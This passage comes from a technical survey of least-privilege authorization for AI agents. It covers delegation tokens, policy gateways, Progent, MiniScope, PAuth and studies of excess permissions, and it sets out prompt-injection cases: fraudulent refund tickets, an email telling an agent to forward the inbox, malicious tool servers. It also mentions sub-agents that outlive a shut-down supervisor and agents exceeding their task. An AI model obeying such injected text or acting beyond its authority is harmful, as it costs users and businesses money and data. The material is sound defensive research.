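The last row applies Red Hat's rule to a chain of two agents. Bob and `reviewer-ops` both have access to Admin, but `summarizer-tech`, which comes between them, does not, so the chain can reach only the public document. Adding agents to the chain can't give it access to more departments.

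Intersecting the user's permissions with the agent's gives the agent less access than the user only if the agent's own list omits something the user can access. Red Hat's `reviewer-general` covers every department, so when it acts for Bob it can read everything Bob can, as it could under impersonation. The intersection also doesn't depend on the task. If Bob wants a summary of one financial report, `summarizer-tech` can still read every Finance document, and limiting it to that report would require a policy written for the task.

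Red Hat's system rejects any agent that isn't acting for a user. The refund desk couldn't run under that rule, because anyone can fill in the contact form and the agent isn't acting for an employee when it handles a ticket. If customers had to sign in first, the shop could intersect the agent's permissions with the customer's, which would restrict `get_order` to that customer's orders. Without a sign-in, the refund agent acts under its own identity and has the same permissions for every ticket.

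Developers have not yet settled how a token should record the user and the agent. Red Hat's example puts the agent in the `sub` field and the user in the `act` field. A draft standard from April 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, does the reverse. A service that follows the draft would take Red Hat's token to mean that the agent had authorized Alice.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

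*Bounded Agents* (2026) criticizes the token exchange that Jones and colleagues define because recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow anyone's permissions. The exchange can produce a narrower token for the next party, but it doesn't compute a reduction at each step.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, build the narrowing into the token. They use a keyed hash, a function H(key, text) that produces a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. It works as follows:

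1. The issuer has a secret key k. It creates a token with the identifier t and the code s₀ = H(k, t).
2. An agent that wants to pass on less authority adds a restriction r₁, such as "refunds up to 50 dollars". It replaces s₀ with s₁ = H(s₀, r₁) and gives the result to a sub-agent.
3. The sub-agent can add a restriction r₂ in the same way, with s₂ = H(s₁, r₂). It can't remove r₁, because that would require s₀, which it never received.
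4. The checker knows k, so it can recompute the whole series and confirm that nobody has removed a restriction.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) specifies what "narrower" should mean for agents. The new grant's operations, data labels and permitted destinations must each be a subset of the old grant's, its purpose must fall within the old purpose, and it must allow fewer further delegations. In one example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and may send results to the user or to internal systems. It permits a formatting agent only to transform and transmit, and to send results only to the user. If the summarising agent tries to add an outside web address, the system rejects the grant before the formatting agent starts work.

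However, a subset can be the whole set, so under these rules a hijacked agent could pass on every operation and destination it has, as long as it allows one fewer level of delegation. The rules prevent authority from growing along the chain, but somebody still has to choose a small grant at the start. *AgentCap* (2026) adds an outside constraint by requiring an explicit rule before one type of agent can delegate to another.

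Taking authority back is harder than passing it on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an operator shuts down a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running unseen. Token exchange, as Jones and colleagues describe it, doesn't solve this, because each exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. AgentCap checks every step in the delegation chain for revocation each time it verifies a token. Revocation is more complicated still when several agents share another agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers a design called VERA, in which the shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid.

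### What agent frameworks provide by default

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how much of this protection comes with widely used agent software. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent can then exceed the authority that somebody delegated to it. They consider four attacks:

- In a confused deputy attack, an attacker leads a program with legitimate authority to use it for someone who lacks it.
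- In a token theft, the attacker copies a token and uses it elsewhere.
- In a privilege escalation, injected text gets an agent to use permissions that its task doesn't require.
- In a sub-agent compromise, the attacker takes over a sub-agent whose permissions are too broad.

They first wrote a baseline system that gives one broad token to every agent and tool and lets the model decide what is allowed. All four attacks succeeded, which was never in doubt, since the baseline has no protection outside the model. Their assessment of existing software tells us more:

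| Software | How Dantuluri and Sundi assessed it | Attacks that its defaults prevent |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | ran it, with a script in place of the model | none |
| CrewAI | inspected the code that runs tools | none |
| AutoGen | inspected the code that runs tools | none |
| MCP | read the authorization specification | token theft, in part |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents and aren't presented as authorization systems, so developers have to add authorization checks themselves. In an independent audit that Dantuluri and Sundi cite, Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits, so the finding seems solid.

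The finer grades for MCP are less reliable. Two of Dantuluri and Sundi's tables contradict each other on whether MCP covers key rotation, revocation and audit logs. Dantuluri and Sundi also credit it with short-lived tokens, which the specification only recommends.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a gateway of about 160 lines of code that issues a narrower token at each delegation and checks every tool call. Each token works only for the agent named in it. The broker stopped all four attacks, rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision.

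They also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with one broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. That average is just the size of the simulated tasks. The result confirms that the broker enforces the limits in its tokens, but it doesn't show how narrow those limits could be for real work.

The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies is true only for some attacks. Dantuluri and Sundi define the attack as one where the agent is authorized but the use isn't intended. A broker that checks calls against a token can stop an unintended use only if the token doesn't allow it. If the refund agent's token allows refunds and a fraudulent ticket leads the model to issue one, the broker will let it through. The tests also didn't use a live model, and both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product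 based on the same principles.

### The refund desk's policy

The shop can now write a policy for its refund agent. A gateway outside the agent applies the same policy to every call that arrives under the agent's certificate, whichever ticket the agent is handling. Each tool's credentials stay in that tool's container.

| Tool | The gateway allows the call if |
|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | the ticket number is a whole number |
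| `get_order` | the order number is a whole number |
| `issue_refund` | the order number is a whole number, and the amount is more than 0 and at most 200 dollars |
| `send_email` | the address is a single email address, and the subject and message are text |
| anything else | never |

Even if a malicious ticket takes complete control of the model, the agent can't pay out $5,000 in one refund, delete an order, change a price or run a command on the shop's machines. It can't reveal the payment service's password, because the agent never receives the password. It also can't send money to a new account, because `issue_refund` has no field for one and the payment service returns the money to the card that paid for the order. Fixed code enforces these limits regardless of what the model does.

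The ceiling applies to each call separately, and the gateway's policy doesn't keep a running total, so a hundred refunds of 200 dollars would all pass, costing 20,000 dollars. The payment service's code can refuse to refund more than the customer paid for an order.

The policy also allows a 150-dollar refund that the shop's rules forbid, and an email that sends one customer's order details to another. In both cases the fields have the right form and the agent has permission to use the tool.

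### One context window for every tool

The refund desk now has separate containers, credentials and rules for each tool. An intruder in the ticket tool's container can't read the payment password or call the payment service directly. So far, the agent version separates its parts about as well as the microservice version does.

But the agent's tools also share the model's context window, which holds the prompt. A ticket's text is still there when the model writes the amount for `issue_refund` and the message for `send_email`. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), the model derives a call's arguments from the available context. The ticket can therefore influence both calls even if each tool has its own credentials.

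Pirch and colleagues compare the context window to a process's memory in an operating system. All four assistants in their study put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, which the researchers regard as a violation of process isolation. In the microservice version of the refund desk, the refund service also receives the ticket's text, but its fixed code treats the text as data, so a sentence in the ticket can't add a call to the program. In the agent version, the same sentence may influence every later call. The payment service's sidecar can't detect that influence, because the call still comes from the expected agent.

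The tool servers pose a similar risk. Suppose the shop adds an outside server to translate customers' messages, and it turns out to be malicious. The server runs in its own container and has no useful credentials, but it writes the tool descriptions and results that the model reads. It can include an instruction to issue a refund, and the agent might follow it, even though the server has no permission to issue refunds itself.

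Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend tracking who passed authority to whom separately from where each piece of content came from. An email inbox involves both, since an agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write what it contains. Identities, gateways and narrowing tokens deal with authority, but they don't record, for example, that a refund call came from a sentence in a stranger's ticket.

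Restarting the agent may not separate one task from the next either. Agyn deletes an idle agent's network identity but restores the agent's files and conversation history when the next message arrives. Those could include an instruction that an attacker planted earlier, which the agent would then read while holding a new, valid certificate.

For an agent, then, the separate part is the whole context window plus every tool the model can call from it. This is a good reason to follow Microsoft's advice to build several narrow agents instead of one that does everything. The shop could have one agent read tickets and look up orders, and a second, with its own context, issue refunds and send emails. A malicious ticket would then reach only the first agent directly.

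The two agents still have to communicate. If the first one writes a free-text summary, an attacker may get the malicious instruction copied into it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that no agent treat another's output as proof of authorization, and that the system check every privileged action again when it happens. For the refund desk, that second check would be the same gateway policy, which approves any refund up to 200 dollars.

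## Working out the least privilege a task needs

The gateway policy for the refund agent has to cover every ticket, so it allows a refund of up to 200 dollars on any order. A ticket about a cracked 40-dollar lamp needs much less permission. To write a narrower policy for that ticket, the shop would have to know which calls the ticket requires before the agent makes them. This is the condition of knowable needs. Services nearly meet this condition because their code shows which calls they make. Agents have no such code, so researchers have tried to infer their needs from the user's request.

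### Reading a service's needs from its code

Operators usually write the policies between services by hand. This is slow, and they have to do it again whenever a release changes the calls that a service makes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Policy Generation for Inter-Service Access Control of Microservices*, present AutoArmor, a tool that extracts the permitted calls from source code. One of their examples is a Python service that builds a product page and fetches the reviews from another service. AutoArmor handles it as follows:

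1. It looks for statements that send a network request, using a list of the library functions that can do so. Here it finds `requests.get(url, headers=headers, timeout=3.0)`.
2. It traces the variable `url` backwards through the program and keeps only the lines that affect its value.
3. It rebuilds the address from those lines. The host name, the port and most of the path are constants in the code. The product number comes from the incoming request, so AutoArmor puts a wildcard in its place. The result is a GET request to `http://reviews:9080/reviews/*`.
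4. When an operator deploys the service, AutoArmor turns the list of requests into Istio policies. It updates them when a new version arrives.

Li and colleagues tested AutoArmor on five open-source applications, which contained 48 services with business code in six programming languages. AutoArmor found all 755 requests that the code made to other services and recovered the full address for 751 of them, or 99.5 per cent. It took a little under a minute per service. An earlier tool that extracted access rules from written documents found 89.4 per cent of the rules. The two figures come from different tests, but code is unsurprisingly a better guide to a program's behaviour than prose about it.

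Because a service runs fixed code, AutoArmor treats any call absent from that code, such as the login service's attempt to create a user, as a sign of a break-in. This inference depends on the source code being available, its programmers being honest, and AutoArmor recognising every library that sends requests. If it misses a library, its policies will refuse legitimate calls.

To test the policies, Li and colleagues sent 3,038 forbidden requests from inside the services of three applications. The policies blocked all of them and none of the normal traffic that the researchers generated. The code never makes any of the forbidden requests, so this result mainly confirms that the policies match the code. An intruder who imitates the service's normal calls would still get through. Wildcards, which appear in 30 of the 96 HTTP requests, widen the range of calls such an intruder can make. For example,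 the code shows that the product page reads reviews, but not which product's reviews it will need next, so a wildcard lets it read the reviews of any product.

One order service in a demonstration web shop accounts for all four addresses that AutoArmor could not recover. The service takes an address from an incoming request and calls it. The address isn't in the code, so analyzing the code can't reveal it. Li and colleagues consider this risky because whoever writes the request can choose where the service connects. The practice is rare among services, but agents get many of their destinations this way.

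### A request instead of a program

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. The developer of an Android app chooses its permissions from a fixed list, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent's permissions have to be predicted from the user's request. Some designs, such as CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write its plan as code first, so that there is again a program to analyse.

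In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The narrowest policy lets the agent open the page for issue 745 and write in its comment box. It gives no access to the rest of GitLab or to anything else in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this policy before the request arrived, but it is fairly easy to write afterwards because the request specifies the action and the issue.

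Then the user asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent now has to read the whole discussion, and it no longer has a reason to post a comment. The page's text, which other people wrote, may already be in the agent's context. If the software that predicts the new permissions reads that context, an instruction hidden on the page can influence the prediction. Clearing the context first is safer, but the agent then loses whatever it learned during the first task. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this as an open problem. They suggest writing policies in languages that a program can analyze to calculate how each new policy changes the agent's overall privileges.

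### A language model as policy writer

Since the request is in ordinary language, a language model is an obvious choice for turning it into a policy. Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian presented in *Contextual Agent Security: A Policy for Every Purpose* (2025), has a model write a separate policy for each task. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues explain in *MiniScope* (2025) that such designs show the policy-writing model only trusted text, which keeps injected instructions away from it. The model can still make mistakes, and Shi, He and colleagues object in *Progent* (2025) that Conseca has no fixed procedure for verifying what the model writes. Their own system, revised in May 2026, has such a procedure for changes to the policy.

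A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, such as `amount <= 40`. As in Istio, forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an explanation and can try something else.

Shi, He and colleagues illustrate the system with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The request doesn't reveal what is on the list, so the policy has to change during the task:

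1. Before the agent reads anything, a policy-writing model derives the first policy, P₁, from the user's request and the list of tools. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list turns out to require a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes P₂, which adds tools for reading emails and posting to Slack.
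3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes P₃, which allows Slack messages only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call.

The policy-writing model needs to see tool results to propose useful changes, so an attacker may be able to influence it. Progent guards against this by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and otherwise it is an expansion. Progent tells them apart with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not.

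Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. Between two approvals the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

In the example, P₃ narrows P₂, so it takes effect at once. If the injected email had led the policy-writing model to add `send_email`, the solver would have classed the change as an expansion, and the agent would have had to wait for approval.

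This is the kind of reasoning about policies that Christodorescu and colleagues asked for, and it prevents an attacker from adding permissions unnoticed. But P₂ also added permissions, and the user wanted them. The to-do list and the attacker's instruction both arrived in emails, and both required new permissions. The solver can detect that a change adds permissions, but someone else has to decide whether the user would want them.

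### Progent on AgentDojo

Several of these projects use AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel booking service and an office with email, calendar and files. In each attack test, the agent works on an ordinary task for the user, and one of its tools returns text containing an injected instruction. The benchmark records how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often it carries out the attacker's task.

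Shi, He and colleagues ran most of their tests with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both as the agent and as the policy writer. They varied who approves changes to the policy:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Progent approves every expansion | 1.0% |
| Progent refuses every expansion | slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

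The agent completed about as many of the users' tasks with Progent as without it. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent.

The 1.0 per cent that Shi, He and colleagues use as their main result comes from the setting that approves every expansion, so the solver's comparison blocked nothing in that test. The protection came from the policy-writing model, which rarely proposed the permissions that the attacker wanted. That is encouraging, but it only shows how one model behaved on one benchmark. The guarantee holds for any model, as long as the approver makes good decisions.

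The good result for a fixed policy also reflects the choice of tasks. Shi, He and colleagues note that many AgentDojo requests state their goals clearly, so a model can work out the necessary calls from the request alone. The benchmark may be less informative about other kinds of work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that nobody has tested runtime policy checks in software repositories, where the documentation often contains real commands that the agent is supposed to run.

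Only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions, but approvals could still be a burden. The researchers had allowed harmless read-only tools in advance, which probably reduced the number of requests. The figure also counts updates rather than tasks, so a long task with many updates could interrupt the user several times.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi, He and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attacks succeeded.

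### How well models name permissions

Progent works only if a model can name the permissions a task requires. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studies this ability with a benchmark called AuthBench. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark instructs each model to follow least privilege and asks it to write the smallest sufficient set of permissions. The model does this before execution, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026). This design separates whether a model knows what a task needs from whether it keeps to those permissions, which an ordinary agent test measures together.

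The MiniScope project measured an easier version of the same ability. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues gave each model a finished plan of calls to real applications and a table of which permissions cover which calls. The model only had to choose the smallest set of permissions that covered the plan. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and two open models in 20 to 34 per cent. The stronger models usually erred by granting too much. On average, GPT-5's choices allowed 3 to 12 per cent more kinds of call than necessary.

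These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But a conventional program can already choose the exact permissions for a known plan. Predicting the plan is harder, and the test provides no evidence of how well models do that.

If a task is repeatable, an engineer can also find out by experiment which permissions it needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) does this for the rule files that coding agents read when they start work on a project, because an attacker can use such a file to request excessive permissions. The paper's tool removes one permission at a time and reruns the task in a sandbox. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. The method requires a task with reliable tests, and it shows only what that task needed. It could also make two permissions both look unnecessary when the task needs one of them, because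 the task would still pass with either one removed.

Even an agent that knows which tool has the fewest privileges may not choose it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested eight models on 544 scenarios, each with six tools that could all do the task. Three of the tools had more privileges than the task needed, and the other three failed with a temporary error on the first call. One version of the test added a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. These labels reduced the rate at which models turned to a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones by up to 19.3 percentage points.

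On four of the models, however, the labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools until each ordinary tool had failed once. Adding an instruction to follow least privilege helped more. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1 per cent of scenarios without using an overpowered tool, compared with 18.8 per cent with neither. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues conclude that labels are a lightweight addition to outside enforcement but can't replace it.

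### A solver with phone-style prompts

MiniScope leaves the choice of permissions to a calculation and the decision to grant them to the user. It starts from the OAuth scopes that applications already publish. If scope A allows every call that scope B allows and some others as well, MiniScope treats A as the broader permission and places it above B in a hierarchy. An agent starts with no permissions, and a request then proceeds like this:

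1. The agent plans which calls it will make and submits the plan.
2. A solver finds the least costly set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of different calls it allows.
3. If the set includes scopes that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope shows a prompt like those on a phone. The user can allow the permission always, once or for this session, or refuse it.
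4. A checker outside the agent compares every call with the granted scopes. It adds the user's real credentials only if the call passes.

Let xᵥ be 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises Σ cost(v)·xᵥ, subject to each planned call being covered by at least one chosen scope.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant too much. Suppose one scope covers calls a and c, another covers a, b and d, and a plan needs a and b. The narrowest scope for a is the first, and the only scope for b is the second, so the agent gets both and can make all four calls. The second scope alone would have been enough, and it allows only three. Such overlaps are common in practice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls come under more than one scope.

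Zhu, Tseng and colleagues show how the prompt can expose an attack. A user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the solver finds that the plan now requires full access to the mailbox. The user, who expected only a reply, can refuse to grant that access.

The solver finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may not be the smallest set for the user's task. If an attacker has changed the plan, the solver will calculate the permissions the attacker needs, and only the user's refusal to grant them can stop the attack. MiniScope also can't restrict what the agent does within a scope. Once the user has allowed the agent to send email, it can send any message to anyone, and Zhu, Tseng and colleagues don't claim that MiniScope prevents attacks that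 stay within an allowed scope.

The MiniScope evaluation measured permissions, delay and prompts, but did not count blocked attacks. MiniScope made requests take 1 to 6 per cent longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it interrupted the user on 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. A language model playing a security-conscious user had to confirm a quarter as often with MiniScope as when every kind of call needed its own permission. Real people might behave differently, particularly after the first few dozen prompts.

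### Letting each service work out the expected call

OAuth can give an agent permission to make transfers, but it can't limit that permission to a transfer of 100 dollars to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that narrower scopes won't solve this, because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient, and some values don't exist until the task is under way. In the paper's system, PAuth, each service reads the user's request and derives the call it should expect.

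Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of the balance of a Citi account from an account at Chase:

1. Before the agent makes any calls, a language model at each bank translates the request into a formula. Chase's formula is a transfer to Citi of `Citi.getBalance(user) / 4`.
2. The agent requests the balance from Citi. Citi returns 400 dollars in a signed record, which PAuth calls an envelope, stating where the number came from.
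3. The agent instructs Chase to pay 100 dollars and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies the signature, calculates 400 / 4 = 100 and makes the payment.

If the agent tries to pay 101 dollars or pay someone else, Chase refers the call to the user. Changing the number in the envelope would invalidate Citi's signature. Injected text can't alter the formula either, because the banks derive it from the user's request alone.

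Sharma, Jiang and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in an extended version of AgentDojo. It accepted every call the tasks required and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, in which the researchers had changed an argument, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. Forty-four of the tasks required at least three calls, so PAuth would spare users many approvals compared with a system that requires one for each call.

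These are the best results of any system here, but PAuth also assumes the most. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. Such requests already meet the condition of knowable needs. If the user tells the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, a service probably couldn't derive a formula before anyone has opened the email. Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated request could lead PAuth to authorize more than the user intended.

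PAuth also requires every service to run a language model and sign its data. Translation errors are less of a concern because PAuth rejects anything unexpected, so a bad translation will usually cause an unnecessary question rather than a wrong payment.

### Showing the agent fewer tools

Progent, MiniScope and PAuth check a call after the model has written it. Other systems remove tools from the model's list before the model chooses one. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, which reconstructs and verifies what each tool does while the agent is offline. During a task, it filters the list at every step and validates calls against the current state. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo attacks. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of such systems should also count the legitimate calls they refuse and the work they create for users, since a system that blocks everything would score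 perfectly on attacks.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes risk-aware causal gating, a method that filters tools by what the task requires next. A developer writes a contract for each tool in advance, listing the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorizations that must come first. At each step, the software looks for a short path of tools from the current facts to the goal and shows the model only the tools that come next on that path.

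A risky tool has a further requirement. For example, `send_email` stays hidden until the fact `recipient_confirmed` is present. An agent that only has to summarise a message is never shown `send_email`, so an instruction in the message can't make the agent use it.

The software also accounts for risk when choosing a path. It scores each path as the number of steps plus λ times the total risk, and chooses the path with the lowest score. A low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk tool as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4. With the default λ = 2, one high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. Three low-risk steps that reach the same goal score only 3, so the software takes the longer path.

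On the researchers' own benchmark, causal gating eliminated the exposure of unauthorized high-risk tools and targeted attacks on them. The agents still completed tasks that legitimately required a risky tool, and tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The method depends on attackers being unable to produce an authorization. If the text of an email could set `recipient_confirmed`, an attacker could write that text, and Iyer and Babu found that the defence collapsed in that case. Causal gating also doesn't restrict how an agent uses a tool once it is available. After the recipient is confirmed, for example, the agent can write anything in the message.

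### One ticket with a cracked lamp

Most of these systems treat the user's request as trusted. That is harder to do at the refund desk, where the request comes from a stranger who filled in a form. The shop's own instruction is only to handle ticket 5127, and everything specific to the case is in the ticket.

Suppose the shop adds a separate field for the order number to its contact form. Ordinary code can then read the number, look up the order and write a policy before the model sees the customer's message. Ticket 5127 names order 8841, which consists of one lamp for 40 dollars. The narrowest policy that still lets the agent do its job is:

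| Tool | Allowed call |
|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | ticket 5127 |
| `get_order` | order 8841 |
| `issue_refund` | order 8841, at most 40 dollars |
| `send_email` | only to the email address on order 8841, with any subject and message |

This policy is much stricter than the general one. Whatever the message contains, the agent can't look up another customer's order, and it can write only to the person who bought the lamp. No language model helped write the policy, so a malicious message can't have influenced it.

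The agent then reads in the message that the lamp and its shade both arrived cracked. The shade cost 25 dollars, and the shop had sent it separately as order 8846. The customer is telling the truth, and the shop's rules allow both refunds. But the policy blocks the agent from looking up or refunding order 8846, so the customer gets 40 dollars instead of 65.

An attacker could write the same message with a stranger's order number in place of 8846. The refund would go to the card that paid for that order, so the attacker wouldn't receive it, but the shop would lose the money. The agent might also mention the stranger's purchases in its reply. If the shop had installed one of the systems above, a refund on order 8846 would probably go as follows:

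| System | What happens to the refund on order 8846 |
|---|---|
| Progent | The call requires an expansion of the policy, so it waits for approval. |
| MiniScope | Permission to issue refunds covers every order, so the call passes. |
| PAuth | The payment service expects a refund only on order 8841, so it refers the call to a person. |
| Causal gating | The check on order 8841 has already revealed `issue_refund`, so the call passes, unless the shop requires a separate authorization for each order. |

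The systems that let the honest customer's refund through would also let the attacker's through. Those that stop the attacker need somebody to make a decision, and that would have to be an employee, because the customer may be the attacker.

People don't screen permission requests very carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but users who approve so many can easily approve a harmful one out of habit. Software can make some of these decisions instead, but it also makes errors. According to Tu and Tu, a classifier that Anthropic uses for this purpose missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its task.

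Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose making additional permissions progressively harder to get. An agent would start with a small baseline of permissions and a limited budget. Each additional permission would use up some of the budget and expire after a while. The deduction would grow as the agent approached a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out. If φ is the share of the combination already present, the deduction is multiplied by 1 / (1 − φ). The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements present and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third.

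An element would still count after the agent gave up the permission that introduced it, because the text the agent read stays in its context. This would help with the GitLab follow-up, where the danger comes from a page the agent has already read. The idea is still only a proposal, and its designers say that how well it works in practice is an open question.

For the lamp, a simpler solution would be to replace the exact order number with a rule that allows any order with the same email address as order 8841. The gateway can't apply this rule from the call alone, since an order number doesn't identify the customer, but the code of the order and payment services can. The rule would allow the refund for the shade and still block one on a stranger's order. It would also block the refund if the customer had used a different email address for the second order, and the shop might not think of that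 case until a customer complained.

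## Excess privilege in services and in agents

Excess privilege is the set of permissions granted but not required, written G \ R, where G is the set granted and R is the set required. For the shop's refund agent, it is whatever the gateway policy allows beyond what the ticket about the cracked lamp requires. After a break-in or a mistake, excess privilege is the part of the blast radius that the owner could have removed without losing any function.

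G is usually easy to find because it is written in a policy. For a service with fixed code, R follows from the calls in the code, as AutoArmor shows. For an open-ended task, R may not be settled until the work is under way, as with the lamp ticket and its second order. If different tools can do the same job, several sets of permissions may also be sufficient. Researchers can therefore compute excess privilege for code, with some error, but for agents they have to estimate it or build test tasks whose requirements they know.

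The answer also depends on which kind of privilege one counts. Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which least privilege applies to an agent: the tools visible to it, the tools the current step needs, the arguments of each call, the amount of data returned to the model, and the authority passed to sub-agents. The refund agent has exactly the four tools it needs, so it has no excess at the first level, and its excess is mostly in the arguments it can pass to those tools.

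### 789 serverless applications

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, measured excess privilege in 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda. Lambda is a serverless platform: developers supply small functions, and AWS runs them on demand. For this purpose the functions are much like microservices, since each can have its own identity and permissions. The researchers' tool, PrivLess, compares the code with the policy:

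1. It builds a table of the permissions that each AWS operation requires, using Amazon's software libraries and documentation. Where these sources disagree, a weighted vote decides.
2. It finds where each function starts, follows the code from there, and collects every request to an AWS service.
3. It looks up each request in the table. Reading a file from S3, Amazon's file store, requires `s3:GetObject`, for example, but reading a particular version of it requires `s3:GetObjectVersion`. Together these permissions form R.
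4. It corrects R against the developer's policy. It drops any permission that the developer never granted, and restores some granted ones that the code analysis could have missed.
5. It expands wildcards in the policy, such as `s3:*` for every S3 operation, and subtracts R from the result.

PrivLess found excess permissions in 47.7 per cent of the applications. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, but the code needed only 1,896. That is an average of about 682 granted and 2.4 needed per application. The paper's introduction gives per-application averages of 418.75 and 1.55, but those figures are close to the totals divided by the 1,293 functions. Either way, developers granted roughly 280 times as many permissions as the code needed.

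These averages overstate the excess privilege of the typical application. The 184 applications with wildcards account for about 98 per cent of all permissions granted. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. However, the totals count only actions, not the files or tables each action can reach. In 354 applications, at least one policy covered every resource in the account.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta checked some of the results by running applications under the reduced policies. On a local imitation of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before. On AWS itself, only 21 of 31 did, though the researchers attribute just one failure to a permission PrivLess had wrongly removed. PrivLess can miss requests that go through third-party libraries. Such errors could change the exact totals but are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

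Much of the excess comes from functions sharing a policy. In 699 of the applications, all functions had the same policy, and only 52 relied entirely on separate policies for each function. The applications with a shared policy had 739 permissions on average, of which PrivLess could typically remove 74 per cent. Those with separate policies had 23, and PrivLess could remove 41 per cent. Developers who write separate policies may be more careful in other ways, so sharing may not account for the whole difference.

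Functions that share a policy can receive permissions they don't need. For example, a task management application has five functions, which create, list, fetch, update and delete records in one database table. They share a policy with six permissions, which makes 5 × 6 = 30 grants. Each function needs only one permission, so five grants would be enough, a reduction of 25/30, or 83.3 per cent. No function uses the sixth permission, `Query`, but removing it would still leave 25 grants, 20 of them unnecessary. Those 20 exist only because the functions share a policy, and they would let an intruder in the function that lists tasks delete every record.

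Some developers also leave permissions in the policy that are meant for other jobs. In a restaurant ordering application, all 11 functions had `codedeploy:*`, a set of permissions for releasing new versions of software. These made up 517 of the application's 570 grants, and no function used any of them while running.

### Kubernetes and its defaults

Developers can also create excess privilege by leaving a setting alone. Linux divides an administrator's powers into capabilities, such as the power to send raw network packets. If a container's developers don't specify any, the software that runs the container gives it a default set, which often includes capabilities the program never uses. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the container would instead get no capabilities unless its developers specified them.

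In *KubeCap*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 150 open-source projects that configure containers for Kubernetes. They found that 74.67 per cent did not set capabilities anywhere. Only 19.33 per cent used the recommended setting, which drops all capabilities so that developers can add back the few they need. Even that figure is generous, because a project counted if a single file contained the setting. They then analyzed the code of 10 projects to find which capabilities each needed. On average, their tool could remove 54.97 per cent of capabilities.

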